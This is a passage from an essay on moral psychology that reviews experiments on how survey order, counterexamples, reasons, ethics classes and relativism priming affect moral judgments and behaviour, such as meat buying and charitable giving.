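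Bourget and Chalmers also tested nine other pairs of related questions and found no significant order effect in any of them. One pair combined the footbridge case with the question of which moral theory is correct. Thinking about whether to push a man off a bridge did not detectably affect whether philosophers called themselves consequentialists. This may be because people remember which theory they hold, but may well have to work out what they think about a case involving a trapdoor.

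A result about metaethics is more puzzling, because it involves two questions with no obvious connection. Cognitivism about moral judgment drew 80 per cent of respondents when that question came before one about whether concepts are innate or learned, and 61 per cent when it came after. Bourget and Chalmers had compared every question with every other in both orders, which makes 9,900 comparisons. A difference this large should appear by chance in about four comparisons in a million, so they could expect about 0.04 in the whole survey. Chance is therefore an unlikely but possible explanation, and they call the result unsettled. If the effect is real, a philosopher's answer to a basic metaethical question can depend on whether an unrelated question came first.

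The doctor should therefore go through her patients in more than one order. She might start one day with the man who begged not to know his prognosis, and another day with a woman who never forgave her family for hiding one. If her verdict on the rule depends on which patient she starts with, she doesn't yet have a reason to revise the rule. Fantl could add that she may distrust an argument that persuades her only when its examples come in a certain order, even if she hasn't found its flaw.

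### Counterexamples and reasons

Philosophers often try to refute a principle by describing a case in which it has terrible implications. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested whether such cases change ordinary people's beliefs. In two experiments, participants considered a dilemma in which the overwhelming majority judged it wrong to maximize utility, which contradicted a utilitarian principle they otherwise strongly endorsed. Afterwards they believed the principle less, and the change lasted several hours.

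This is reflective equilibrium on a small scale, but the participants may not have been strongly committed to the principle. People can agree that one should always save the most lives because it sounds humane, then discover how sweeping the principle is. A committed utilitarian has heard the surgeon case many times and has an answer ready. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people refine principles they have never tested than of how they abandon principles they live by.

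Reasons that come from other people seem to have less effect. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018), participants chose between two options in a moral dilemma, read reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both, and then chose again. Opposing reasons changed more decisions than supporting reasons did, but the difference was consistently small. Most people kept their original decision whatever they read, and that decision predicted the final one far better than the reasons did.

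Participants also rated the reasons on their own side more highly, which Stanley and colleagues take as evidence of bias. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since an unbiased person who chose an option because she found the reasons for it stronger would also rate them higher. She may also have thought of the opposing reasons before choosing, in which case reading them should not change her mind.

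The two findings may be compatible, partly because the researchers measured different things. If someone's confidence in a view falls from 80 to 60 per cent, a rating scale can show a large change, but she will still choose the same option if she has only two. The pressure also came from different sources. In the counterexample experiments, people found that a principle clashed with one of their own judgments, which is harder to dismiss than someone else's reason.

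Reflection may also favour some moral views over others. PsyPost reports a study by Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski, who found that people became more sensitive to moral norms in dilemmas when they thought about the reasons for their choices. The researchers did not control which reasons people thought about, so it is unclear what produced the effect. But the finding fits one of Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results, in which participants who had to reflect judged pushing or dropping a man more harshly than the others did, while their ratings of Switch hardly differed. If thinking longer tends to make people stricter about killing one person to save five, the doctor should not assume that a longer review will be more neutral.

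### From the classroom to the cafeteria

People can change their minds about a moral question without changing how they live. In a survey Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust published in 2014, 60 per cent of American ethics professors said it was morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers. But 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten some at their last evening meal, about the same proportion as the other philosophers.

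In an experiment published in 2020, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article and spent 50 minutes in a discussion group, and could also watch a related video. In a later questionnaire, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group.

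The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students, so they didn't have to rely on what students said about their diets. Before the class, 52 per cent of purchases of at least $4.99 included meat in both groups. Afterwards, the figure was 45 per cent in the meat group and still 52 per cent in the charity group.

That is a modest change, but a surprisingly large one for a single class. If only the extra 14 per cent of students who came to disapprove of factory farming had changed their diets, and they had been buying meat as often as everyone else, they would all have had to give it up entirely to produce the observed drop of about 7 points (0.14 × 52). It seems more likely that many students cut down a little, including some who had disapproved of factory farming all along without acting on it.

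In a follow-up with 730 students, the same researchers assigned everyone an article by James Rachels arguing for vegetarianism. Half the students also watched a film with footage from factory farms. The share who thought that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, and the film made no detectable difference. Among the students whose receipts the researchers could check, the share of purchases that included meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent. This supports the first result, but less firmly than another controlled experiment would, because no group went without the article, so something else about that part of the term might have changed what students bought.

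Neither study shows that the students changed a foundational commitment. Rachels starts from the principle that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason, which most of his readers already accept, and then describes how farms treat animals. A student he persuades can change her conduct without changing her foundational commitments, as John Newton did when he finally turned against the slave trade.

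### Priming relativism and realism

Two papers from 2013 each describe two experiments on whether people behave worse when something unsettles their belief in moral facts. If people do, Yudkowsky's advice to change one's metaethics but not one's conduct may be hard to follow.

The psychologists Tage Rai and Keith Holyoak tested whether exposure to relativism, the view that what is right depends on one's culture or outlook, affects moral behavior. Some participants read a relativist argument for tolerating female genital mutilation, and others read an argument that it is wrong everywhere. Those who read the relativist argument were more likely to cheat in a raffle. In a second experiment, people who read a definition of morality in absolute terms reported less willingness to commit petty theft than people who read one in relative terms.

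Liane Young and A. J. Durwin tested whether considering moral realism affects charitable giving. A street canvasser collecting for poor children first asked some passers-by whether they agreed that some things are just morally right or wrong wherever you come from. She asked others whether they agreed that there are no absolute right answers to moral questions. Those asked the realist question were twice as likely to donate. In a second experiment, online participants who had considered realism said they would give more to a charity of their choice than those who had considered anti-realism.

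Young and Durwin's results are less worrying for someone giving up realism than they first appear. In the street experiment, passers-by who heard the anti-realist question donated about as often as those who heard neither question, so raising doubts about moral facts didn't make people less generous. Affirming moral facts seemed to make them more generous, but the realist question may have worked simply by reminding people of right and wrong before someone asked them for money.

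Rai and Holyoak's raffle result has a different problem, because their two arguments also differed on whether to tolerate a practice that most readers find appalling. Reading a respectable-looking case for tolerating it might make people more relaxed about cheating even if it didn't change their view of moral truth.

The effects themselves are also doubtful. Neither paper seems to have a well-known independent replication, and research of this type has a poor replication record. According to the Experimental Philosophy Blog, the lesson of recent research is that small changes to people's surroundings, such as a dirty desk, do not radically shift their moral judgments. An argument about relativism is less trivial than a dirty desk. A closer parallel is a 2008 study in which Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported that people cheated more after reading that free will is an illusion. But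 when Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues tried to reproduce that effect in a series of studies published in 2020, they found little or no evidence of it.

The safest conclusion is that nobody knows whether losing a belief in moral facts makes people behave worse. Joel Marks gives a fairly reassuring account of his own case. The results of these experiments are too fragile to contradict it, and they can't support it either, because the passers-by had only a few seconds between the canvasser's question and her request.

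### Minutes and decades

A person can revise a questionnaire answer about an imaginary surgeon in a minute, but a moral commitment she has held for thirty years is harder to change because so much else in her life depends on it.

Brief experiments also can't distinguish influences that build up from ones that fade. Suppose that the doctor meets a counterexample to her rule every month, that each one lowers her confidence by 5 percentage points, and that a fraction k of the effect of earlier counterexamples remains when the next one arrives. Her total loss of confidence will approach 5/(1 − k) points, which is 10 points if half of the effect remains each month and 50 if nine-tenths remains. In both cases, a researcher who tested her six hours after the first counterexample would find almost the whole effect still there.

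In a longer experiment, Andrew Jalil and colleagues randomly assigned some American college students to hear a 50-minute talk on how eating meat affects the climate and health. They tracked the students' meal purchases and reported in 2023 that those who heard the talk were still buying less meat three years later. The talk wasn't about the ethics of killing animals, so it may have changed what students knew more than what they valued. But the experiment shows that a short lesson can have a lasting effect on conduct.

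The studies of philosophers are also informative about long-held views, because the participants had decades of experience. Most were over 45, and many had known the trolley problem for much of their careers. Long familiarity evidently doesn't stop a person's judgments about cases from wavering, though it may do more to keep her theories stable.

A medical school could come closer to testing a commitment like the doctor's by randomly assigning some new students to regular discussions about telling patients the truth. With everyone's permission, it could then compare the letters that both groups wrote to patients five and twenty years later. This would still mostly test how such a commitment forms and whether it gradually changes. To learn what makes a fifty-year-old doctor give one up, researchers would have to wait for it to happen, and they could not randomly choose which doctors it happened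 to.
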